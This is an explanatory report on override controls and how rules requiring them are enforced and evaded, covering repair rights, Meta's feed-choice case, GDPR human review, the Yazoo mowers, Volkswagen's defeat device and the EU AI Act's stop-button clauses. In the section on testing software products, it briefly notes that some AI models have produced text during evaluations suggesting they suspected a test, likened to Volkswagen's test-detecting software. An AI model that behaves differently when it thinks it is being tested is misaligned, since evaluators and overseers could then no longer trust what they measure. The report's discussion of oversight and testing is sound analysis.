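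A legal right to a tool does little good if the tool is too expensive or too slow to use. Car repair in the United States is a good example because the 2014 agreement has been in place for more than a decade. Wiens and colleagues surveyed independent shops and found that 88% of the mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year for lack of software. About one repair in five needed a manufacturer's software, and the mechanics spent an estimated 1.25 hours each time buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting. The report's estimate of the total loss is 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion.

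These figures come from campaigners, and mechanics with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Mechanics can also work on another car while a download runs, so the $12 billion estimate is likely too high. The report's suggestion that locked software helps explain the 122% rise in car insurance prices since 2012 is even weaker, because more expensive cars and medical care also raise premiums. But even if the true lost time is half of what was reported, each such repair would still involve more than half an hour of paperwork and waiting.

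According to the same report, every brand but Tesla charges thousands of dollars a year for service manuals, so the price is partly a choice. The report proposes making manuals and basic diagnostic software free and capping the price of other software at $100 a month or $1,000 a year for each car. A cap is easier to enforce than "fair and reasonable terms" because it only requires comparing two numbers, but it could discourage a maker from improving its tools. The FTC's list of factors avoids that problem but leaves more room for dispute.

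Delay has limited access to repair as effectively as price. Oregon can't fine a company under its 2024 law until July 2027, and in Massachusetts an appeal is still undecided most of a decade after the state's second vote on repair. *Techdirt*'s *Companies Are Simply Ignoring Many New State ‘Right To Repair’ Laws* (2024) criticized this noncompliance. Two years later Bode (2026), writing for the same site, could still find no case of a state enforcing its repair law.

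Private companies have started to sue instead. In August 2026, Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, filed three suits under Colorado's law against Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes film cameras. Acme says it has received hundreds of requests from owners and could not get the parts, manuals and software to help them. It loses business every time a manufacturer refuses, so it has more reason to see the cases through than a motorist with one broken car.

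## Overrides in software and automated decisions

In software, an override is often a setting or a legal right rather than a physical control. Someone who doesn't want an app to choose what they read can change a setting, and a European whose loan application a computer has rejected can ask a person to review it. A mower keeps the handle control it was built with, but a software company can move, reset or remove a setting in an update that reaches every customer overnight. How much the right to human review helps depends on how carefully the reviewer considers the case.

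### Choosing a feed without profiling

Facebook and Instagram order posts by profiling, which means predicting from people's past behaviour what will hold their attention. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, gives users some control over this. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Article 27 requires the control for choosing between versions to be directly and easily accessible. Article 25 bans designs that manipulate people or interfere with their free choice. Platforms can still make the profiled feed the default.

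Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offered an unprofiled feed but hid it behind a logo, according to *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* by EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups. People who switched to it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The profiled feed also came back whenever the user closed the app, according to IRIS Merlin, a European bulletin on media law. Meta had a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, since the profiled feed has more room for advertisements based on people's behaviour.

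The DSA also makes the largest platforms pay for independent audits, but the auditors missed the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audit reports, reports that the accounting firm EY inspected Meta's feed control and found it "directly and easily accessible". The auditors confirmed that the control existed but overlooked how people experienced it. Their reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical, although the two are different products.

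In April 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and three other organisations complained to the Irish regulator that oversees Meta. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure because the Netherlands was to hold a parliamentary election on October 29. The court ruled on October 2. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the judges did not accept that users who move to another part of the app have deliberately chosen to return to the profiled feed. The judges said that making people choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue".

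The court gave Meta two weeks to keep a user's choice of feed when the user moved around the app or closed it, and to make the choice easy to reach on the screens the court listed. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply. The appeal court then suspended the order until December 31, so the old design was still in place when the Dutch voted. Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. The appeal court accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic, but Meta had overstated the time it needed by at least a factor of two.

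In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta dropped its main objections a day before the hearing at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and lost on the rest. The court raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because it considered €5 million too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's size. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta's revenue was about $164 billion in 2024, so it takes in the amount of a day's penalty in less than half a minute.

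The appeal court was less demanding about the design of the control. On iPhones, Instagram users reach the other feed by tapping a small "v" next to the words "For You". Bits of Freedom said this was unclear, but the judges found it plausible that people would recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. They may well be right, but a test with a few dozen users would have been better evidence, as it was for refrigerator releases. The court also did not rule on the complaint about lost functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. The order therefore does not stop Meta from making the unprofiled feed less useful than the profiled one.

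Checking compliance took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that Meta introduced the changes in phases, and that at least 4% of users still had the old design two months after many others had the new one. Meta also routinely shows users different versions of a screen to find out which works better, so anything odd a tester saw could have been an experiment, a bug, or a breach of the order. A technician can test one refrigerator and learn about every unit of that model, but two people with the same app may have different controls. By August 2026 Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta seemed to be obeying every part of the order.

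The victory is limited to the Netherlands, and Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, has not said what counts as an acceptable feed control. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that the Commission reached a preliminary finding in July 2026 that the design of Facebook and Instagram is addictive, which could lead to a fine of billions of euros.

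Other platforms can also make the choice unattractive. YouTube lets people switch off profiling, but EDRi says that those who do so get a blank screen and lose their watch history. It filed a complaint about this in March 2026. A blank screen may satisfy a demand for an option without profiling while giving the user nothing to watch.

It is unclear how many people want such a feed. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the usefulness of a completely non-personalised feed "quite debatable", and Fabbri asks whether users will use the control they have won. Low use would not have proved much while the setting kept resetting, because usage figures would not distinguish people who had tried it and given up from people who preferred the profiled feed. The choice now persists in the Netherlands, so Dutch figures would be more informative if Meta released them.

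### Devices in the home

On August 30, 2022, a hot day in Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers out of their smart thermostats for several hours. These customers had joined a program that paid them $100 to sign up and $25 a year to let Xcel turn down their air conditioning when demand for electricity was high. They had always been able to override the change, but this time their thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and would not accept a new temperature. Some customers said their homes reached 88°F (31°C).

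Xcel replied that the scheme was voluntary and that it had not needed to block the override in the previous six years. A power plant had failed during the heat, and a blackout would have cut off air conditioning for far more people. The customers had also accepted payment. This is a strong defence, but after six summers in which the override worked, customers had learned to rely on it. Xcel could have protected the grid at less risk to them by setting a maximum indoor temperature above which they regained control.

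The customers could not override the utility's instructions, even from the thermostat on their own wall. The buttons on a smart thermostat only send a signal to software, which in this case gave the utility priority. The red cord on a garage door opener, by contrast, works in a blackout because it acts directly on the mechanism.

Amazon removed an override in 2025. Some of its Echo smart speakers in the United States had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which converted speech to text on the device and sent Amazon only the text. The company emailed owners that the setting would stop working on March 28 because it was adding generative AI features that relied on Amazon's servers. It moved people who had used the setting to one that sends recordings to Amazon, which deletes them after processing.

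People who had no interest in the new features lost the setting too, even though they had bought the speaker with it. They could either accept the change or stop talking to the speaker. Maintaining a separate system for a small number of customers costs money, and Amazon's servers can do more than a cheap speaker can, but this doesn't explain why those people had to lose the setting.

The DSA's feed rules would not have helped them, because those rules cover online platforms, not household devices. A regulator can test a trunk release before anyone buys the car and be fairly sure it will still be there in five years. A rule for connected devices would also need to cover updates, for example by forbidding the maker to remove a required control while the product is in use.

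### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

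*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer whose computer sets the terms of a customer's policy. The insurer could comply by running a telephone line on which the customer can ask a human to reconsider. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that some lawyers call Article 22 the Kafka provision and that a similar rule in the previous EU law was seldom applied.

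The ban covers decisions that are "solely" automated, so it appears not to apply when software advises an employee who then makes the decision, which is how software is mostly used. A company therefore has a reason to put an employee at the end of the process, however little that employee does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this rewards companies for claiming to have a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin on human oversight, lists several mistaken assumptions about such oversight, including that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it.

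The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA disclosed only the general method, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only calculated scores and the bank made the decision.

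The court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding. Otherwise, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

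After SCHUFA, a system is not exempt from Article 22 merely because an employee passes on its answer. The ruling leaves open how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score, so a lender that departs from the score in one case in five could argue that its staff make the decisions. The ruling also barely addresses the quality of the review. Even a company that accepts that Article 22 applies can respond to a request for human intervention by having someone read the score and agree with it.

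### Whether reviewers catch errors

People who review a computer's recommendations may tend to accept them too readily (automation bias) or reject them even when they are right (algorithm aversion). A large experiment by the European Commission's research centre found signs of both.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Participants chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant later performed well. About a third decided alone, about a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had,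 and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Participants who decided without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Participants still overrode the AI often. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Many of their overrides matched their own preferences, such as Germans choosing Germans, so the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

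In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment paid them for picking good performers, not for being fair, which probably made them less inclined to correct the bias, but real recruiters often have similar incentives.

Other evidence on overrides is just as mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI advice in courts, reports that judges in one American trial followed a risk tool's advice 70% of the time. Other studies in the review found that judges often overrode the advice, and some judges did better than the algorithm. But departures from the advice in sentencing also varied with the defendant's race, so frequent overrides are not necessarily good ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people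 monitoring an algorithm intervened least often on its least accurate recommendations.

Automation bias seems to depend on who the reviewers are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in it. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs.

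*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Their training may explain the difference, but so may who gets into the academy and who agreed to take part, since fewer than half of the invited cadets did.

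Two findings suggest that better AI may not make human review easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a human lowered performance where the AI was better, but the combination did better than either alone where the human was better.

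An override can also cause a disaster when the system is right. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Green's critique and the replies

The main critique of human review as a legal safeguard comes from Green (2021), who surveyed policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some of these policies, like Article 22, restrict decisions made "solely" by computer. Green objected that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore provide cover for flawed algorithms. An agency can buy a bad system, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when it goes wrong.

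Green would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

Some of Green's critics accept most of the evidence but think that human review can work in the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four: the reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The design of the system, the reviewer's own abilities and the working environment can each help or hinder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns similar ideas into working practices:

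- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the computer's recommendation.
- They give a written reason when they agree with it, as well as when they disagree.
- They have enough time for each case, and overriding doesn't hurt their performance figures.
- Someone else rechecks a sample of the cases in which they agreed.

These measures are plausible, but the first removes much of the saving that led the company to buy the system. A loan officer who has to assess every application before looking at the score saves no time by having it. A company that bought the software to cut staff will resist that rule more than a rule that only requires a human signature.

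The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of oversight that worked, including British child welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also describes an experiment by its writers in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article proposes requiring companies to test human oversight. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, and the two differ mostly on what should happen when the oversight fails the test. Green would bar the agency from using the algorithm with that form of oversight.

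Most of these experiments also do not test the situation that Article 22 is meant for. Their reviewers worked through a series of cases with no reason to suspect any one of them. Someone who contests a decision under Article 22 makes a specific complaint and often supplies a fact that the computer did not have, such as that a debt belonged to somebody else with the same name. Checking that complaint is much easier than looking for a rare error among hundreds of correct answers. Such reviews therefore seem likely to do better, though these experiments cannot confirm it.

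Review on request works only if people know that a computer made the decision, suspect that it was wrong and bother to object. It will therefore miss many errors that a good routine check would catch, including most discrimination, since a rejected applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else. To address this, Gaube and colleagues recommend separate oversight in which staff look for patterns across many decisions and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

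## How override rules are enforced and evaded

A rule that requires an override does little unless someone checks the products. Some checks happen before sale and others years later. Enforcement also depends heavily on whether the maker has to prove that the control works or the authorities have to prove that it doesn't.

### Checking before and after sale

Under self-certification, a company declares that its product complies and starts selling it. American carmakers do this for safety standards. So do mower makers, who must issue a certificate, according to CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers Walk Behind*.

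The regulator checks some products later. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 401 Interior Trunk Release* (2007) sets out how contract laboratories test the release inside a car's trunk. A laboratory gets an ordinary new car, for example from a dealer. A tester climbs into the trunk while an assistant waits outside, ready to open it. Once the tester's eyes have adjusted to the dark, the release must be visible. The tester then operates it three times with no key in the ignition and three times with the engine idling, and the lid must unlatch each time. If the release is automatic, the tester lies as still as possible for up to six minutes, and the lid should open within five. A laboratory that finds a failure must telephone NHTSA within 24 hours.

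A gauge records how hard the tester had to pull, but the rule sets no maximum force, so a car can't fail for requiring too much. But NHTSA warns carmakers that passing these tests does not guarantee compliance, so they can't safely design only for the tests.

Under type approval, a maker must satisfy an authority before selling a product. China requires this for cars, and the United States requires it for exhaust emissions. The authority can stop a fault before it reaches buyers, but it may see only what the maker shows it. A report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT, 2015), found that emissions on the road had not fallen as much as emissions in European approval tests.

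In market surveillance, authorities test products already on sale, as NHTSA does with car trunks. Recalls, fines and private suits come later. Private suits place the greatest burden on the person harmed, who has to pay for lawyers and experts.

| System | Who has to prove what | How long correction can take |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Nobody before sale; the regulator must find the fault afterwards | Until somebody tests the product |
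| Type approval | The maker must show compliance before sale | No time if the test catches the fault, years if it doesn't |
| Market surveillance | The authority must show that a product on sale fails | Days for a trunk test, longer for the repair |
| Recall | The authority must show a defect, unless the maker agrees to act | Three years for Tesla's door labels in China |
| Fine | The authority must prove a violation | Nearly 16 months from public accusation to plea agreement for Volkswagen |
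| Private suit | The buyer must prove the wrong and the loss | Nine or ten years for Volkswagen owners in Italy and the Netherlands |

The Volkswagen owners were suing over software that cheated on emissions tests, which regulators exposed in 2015. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), Volkswagen lost all five Dutch cases in the lower courts and appealed before settling. Owners still had to register and prove they had owned one of the cars. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the Italian settlement paid more than 60,000 owners up to €1,100 each.

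### Five ways around a rule

The cases so far, together with two told below, suggest five main kinds of evasion:

- **A control that people can't use.** The unlabelled door lever in the 2022 Tesla Model 3 is an example.
- **A product relabelled out of scope.** The maker calls it something that the rule doesn't cover, as the mower company Yazoo did.
- **Delay.** Carmakers sued over the Massachusetts repair law, and Deere offered farmers a voluntary agreement in place of legislation.
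- **Removal by update or menu design.** Amazon withdrew a privacy setting from speakers that people already owned, and Meta's app kept undoing the user's choice of feed.
- **A product that behaves differently when tested.** Volkswagen's diesel cars did this.

Only the last of these necessarily involves deception. Delay is usually lawful, since companies have the right to sue and lobby, and sometimes they are right that a rule is bad.

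American consumer law makes it easy for manufacturers to delay safety rules, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission has to defer to an adequate voluntary standard. *Industries turn to Bracewell lobbyists to scuttle product safety rules* (Levin, 2019) describes manufacturers who wait for years while the agency develops a rule, then revive their own standard when a vote approaches.

Portable generators followed this pattern. Their exhaust killed 849 people from 2005 to 2016. In 2007 manufacturers told the Commission that it was too early to require either cleaner engines or sensors that shut the generator off as carbon monoxide builds up. In 2016 one company announced a cleaner generator, and the Commission voted 4–1 to propose a rule. The trade association then began adding automatic shutoffs to its voluntary standard. Shutoffs were cheaper than cleaner engines, but the Commission's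 engineers thought they were less effective.

Buyers did get a safety feature from this, and the industry's lobbyist told Levin that retailers insist on voluntary standards anyway. But the industry accepted shutoffs only when the alternative was a stricter rule, nine years after calling them premature.

Makers of off-road vehicles went to Congress instead. In 2015, with more than 460 deaths on record, two senators sponsored a bill to block a stability rule until the National Academy of Sciences had studied it. The bill provided no money for the study, which would have cost up to $1 million. The Commission settled for a stronger voluntary standard.

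### Yazoo's commercial mowers

Yazoo Manufacturing, of Jackson, Mississippi, made walk-behind mowers with large wheels for rough ground. The mowers lacked the blade stop that the mower rule required. The rule exempts very large machines, but only if they cut a path at least 30 inches wide, weigh at least 200 pounds and have at least 8 horsepower. Yazoo's mowers did not qualify because the widest cut only 26 inches.

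On June 25, 1982, five days before the rule took effect, Yazoo's lawyers asked the Commission to treat the mowers as commercial products, which the rule doesn't cover. They argued that the mowers were heavier and more expensive than household models, and that Yazoo sold them to military bases, prisons and cemeteries and advertised only in trade journals. The company knew of four accidents, three of them caused by thrown objects. The Commission's economic staff supported the request.

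The CPSC's general counsel, Martin Katz, replied on August 16 that the mowers were consumer products because consumers bought them more than occasionally (CPSC, 1982). He added that neither the risk of injury nor the cost of complying affected that question.

Yazoo protested that the Commission had recently exempted similar mowers made by competitors, and said it needed an answer before Labor Day to keep its workforce. At a meeting on August 27, its president, James Kerr, conceded that a consumer might want one of its mowers to clear growth beside a lake or mow around a summer home. Yazoo offered to instruct its dealers to sell only to commercial users and to put a warning decal on each mower.

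On September 2, four days before Labor Day, Katz accepted the commercial label, with conditions. He wrote that the sales figures alone would have made this difficult, so the decision rested mainly on a prediction that consumer sales would fall. He also objected to two parts of Yazoo's plan:

- Yazoo wanted to tell dealers that the Commission had "classified" the mowers as commercial. Katz thought dealers might take this as an endorsement, or as a permanent ruling. He told Yazoo to write instead that the mowers were not for consumer use and did not meet the standard.
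- Some of the advertisements seemed to address consumers. One told of a customer who used to spend more than seven hours "cutting his lawn" and now took half that time.

The Commission was right to make Yazoo supply the evidence, but much of it was estimates from Yazoo's president and distributors, who all wanted the exemption. The letter said Katz could change the decision if new information showed more consumer use, but it set no review date and did not require Yazoo to report its sales.

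In 1991 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced that since June 1982 consumers had been buying Yazoo walk-behind mowers that lacked a blade stop, despite a bright yellow decal that said "COMMERCIAL USE ONLY". According to CPSC's *Yazoo Mfg Co Initiates Safety Modification Program for Walk-Behind Lawn Mowers*, Yazoo developed a kit that added a blade brake and offered it to people who had bought a mower for personal use. It had also stopped making high-wheel mowers without the blade stop. Neither the company nor the Commission knew of any injury that the missing control had caused.

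Yazoo may not have set out to evade the rule, since it asked openly and dropped the model that consumers bought most. Still, the label let it sell mowers without the blade stop for about nine years, and the remedy depended on the company staying in business. In May 2000, CPSC added a notice that Yazoo no longer makes mowers, that repairs are no longer available, and that consumers should stop using the machines.

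### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen evaded a limit on exhaust, not a rule about overrides, but the same trick could work on any control that software operates.

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA. A car drives on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The manufacturer sends in the results, describes every device that weakens the emission controls in some conditions, and gives a reason for each. The EPA won't certify a car with a "defeat device", which is broadly one that weakens the controls in normal driving without a justification such as protecting the engine.

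In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides was about to apply in full. The company later admitted, in a statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Justice Department, that supervisors had realised they could not meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would want. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the emissions test's published speed sequence. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and cut them back at other times, when it emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount. Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught.

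Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated with a larger engine that cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution. The car injected less of the solution on the road than in emissions tests, so it didn't need a larger tank that would have taken up trunk space.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test. To recognise tests more reliably, the software also checked the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change during maintenance in cars it had already sold, and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

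The exposure began when ICCT contracted West Virginia University to measure emissions from European diesel cars on American roads. The university proposed a budget of $193,662 and got about $69,387, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes, through cities, on highways and up and down hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

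On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 stayed within the limit except on the hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Both Volkswagens passed easily on the rollers in California's official laboratory. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions per kilometre were about 16 times what the laboratory had measured.

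Thompson and colleagues cautioned against generalising from three cars, but California's emissions regulator, the Air Resources Board, began asking Volkswagen to explain the gap. For well over a year, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered fixes they knew would not address the cause.

Because Volkswagen needed a new certificate every year, the regulators did not have to prove that the company was cheating. They could refuse to approve the 2016 models until they got a convincing answer, and they threatened to. On August 19, 2015, an employee defied instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA made the case public on September 18.

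Type approval had failed to detect the software for years, but it gave the regulators the power to force an admission. That power had limits. In January 2015 CARB had withheld approval of the larger diesel models. Audi assured it on March 24 that they did not have the problem, and CARB approved them the next day, although they did have it.

The American cases cost Volkswagen about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each of the 585,000 or so cars. That total includes $4.3 billion in penalties and earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The worldwide cost had passed €32 billion by May 2024, according to Claims Journal, and Volkswagen was still recording expenses for the affair in its *Annual Report 2025*. In May 2025, a German court sentenced four former executives after a four-year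 trial, according to Ara's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025).

American owners did far better than Italian ones. Most Americans were offered $5,100 to $10,000 plus the value of the car, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that over 86% of those who completed claims returned the car instead of having it repaired.

Penalties this large should deter other companies, but only if they expect to be caught. The EPA had previously accused several manufacturers of using defeat devices, including Volkswagen in 1973.

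### Testing products that run on software

A car's trunk latch works the same way whoever pulls the handle, but software can behave differently when it detects a test. A connected device can use its location, the age of the account and the order in which someone tries its functions, which gives it more clues than the Volkswagen Jetta had during emissions tests. Some AI models have produced text during evaluations raising the possibility that they were being tested.

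As a first precaution, inspectors should buy the product in a shop and test it as sold, because a maker can specially prepare any sample it sends in.

The inspector should also choose the test conditions. A week after the Volkswagen announcement, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Volkswagen's settlement also required it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable instrument used to catch it. An inspector could test a smart lock by using it in an ordinary flat for a few weeks, then cutting the power one evening without warning to see whether a visitor can get out.

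Manufacturers can fairly object that they need to know what they are designing for. They can also object that results on the road vary widely, as the BMW's tenfold excess on hills shows, so a bad reading doesn't prove cheating. A regulator could publish the limit and the range of conditions while keeping the exact test secret. It could then require the maker to explain any large gap between laboratory and ordinary use, as CARB did.

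Products have to be tested again after updates. Volkswagen used an update to make the cheating software better in cars that already had certificates, and inspectors who tested only new cars would have missed the change. A regulator can't test every update to every product, but it could require makers to report any update that affects a required control, and it could then retest a few units from customers' homes. Makers should be able to release urgent security fixes immediately and have the retest done afterward.

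## What AI law requires today

The EU's AI Act requires companies to build in a way to stop certain AI systems, but the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027. The Act gives that control to businesses that use the systems, not to people who have a robot at home. The United States has no comparable law in force, and the main bill in Congress would give the control to AI developers and the government.

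### The override clauses in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its override requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, if the AI affects safety and the product needs an outside body's approval before sale.

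Article 14 sets out what human overseers must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must supply the system so that they can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
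- interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The power to reverse an output helps only while someone can still undo the effect. A recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, but a nurse can't take back a dose that an AI-controlled pump has already given, so the power to stop the pump matters more.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" but, unlike the mower and refrigerator rules, sets no limit that a laboratory could measure. It doesn't specify how fast the stop must work or where the button must be, and Perez notes that the Act never defines a safe state. The article's only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national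 or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

The article also leaves the maker some room to avoid building in any oversight measures. The maker can build them into the system "when technically feasible", or specify measures for the customer to carry out. A company could therefore try to comply by adding a line to the manual that tells staff to close the program. It would have to defend that choice in the technical documents it prepares before sale, and Perez points out that an authority can restrict or recall a system whose documents are missing. But an authority that finds the documents in order may never test the stop itself, much as happened in the audit of Meta's feed control.

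### Who may use the stop

The Act calls the maker of a system its provider and the organisation using it the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. So a hospital must train someone to stop its AI-controlled pump, and must take the pump out of use if it seems dangerous.

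The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity", such as a person using it at home. Article 14 lists what the deployer's overseers must be able to do, so the maker of a device sold only to households could argue that it doesn't have to provide the stop button on that list. Household products probably still fall under the article's opening requirement that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Even so, the owner would have to rely on that general requirement, while a hospital using AI could cite the explicit stop-button clause.

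That argument won't matter for many household devices, because they aren't high-risk. Amendments in July 2026 narrowed the meaning of "safety component", the test for whether to regulate AI inside a product. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Face recognition in a smart lock is a convenience, but its failure could trap someone in a fire, so the exception should apply even if the maker calls the feature a convenience. Even then, the lock wouldn't be high-risk unless it needed outside approval, and the amendments disregard approvals required solely for other reasons, such as radio interference. Smart locks and speakers will therefore probably stay outside Article 14, even if their failure would be dangerous.

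Public authorities cannot operate an AI system's stop control themselves. According to Perez, national authorities can order a company to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use. For general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, the Commission can demand a restriction, withdrawal or recall. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company may have up to fifteen working days to correct a non-compliant system, which is too long to help someone whose hand is caught in a machine.

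There is good reason not to give officials a remote stop control, since intruders could exploit it and a ministry can't tell whether a patient is connected to a pump. It is sensible to leave the decision to the person beside the machine, provided that person has a way to stop it. The Act comes close to guaranteeing this for machines used in hospitals, but not for those used in kitchens.

### A later start, and an exemption for older models

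The override duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier, moved the dates.

| Type of system | Old start | New start | Models first sold before the new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
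| Part of a regulated product, such as a lift | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Part of a machine, such as a factory robot | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028, through machinery law | Depends on rules the Commission has still to write |

The deployer's duties to assign overseers and suspend a risky system start on the same later dates, according to *Article 26* in the online edition of the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The authorities' procedure for dangerous AI systems has applied since August 2, 2026, but an authority that examines a dangerous hiring tool in 2027 can't yet fault its maker for leaving out a stop function. The amended Act applies to companies with older high-risk systems "only if" the design changes significantly. A company could argue from those words that the procedure doesn't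 cover older systems without such changes.

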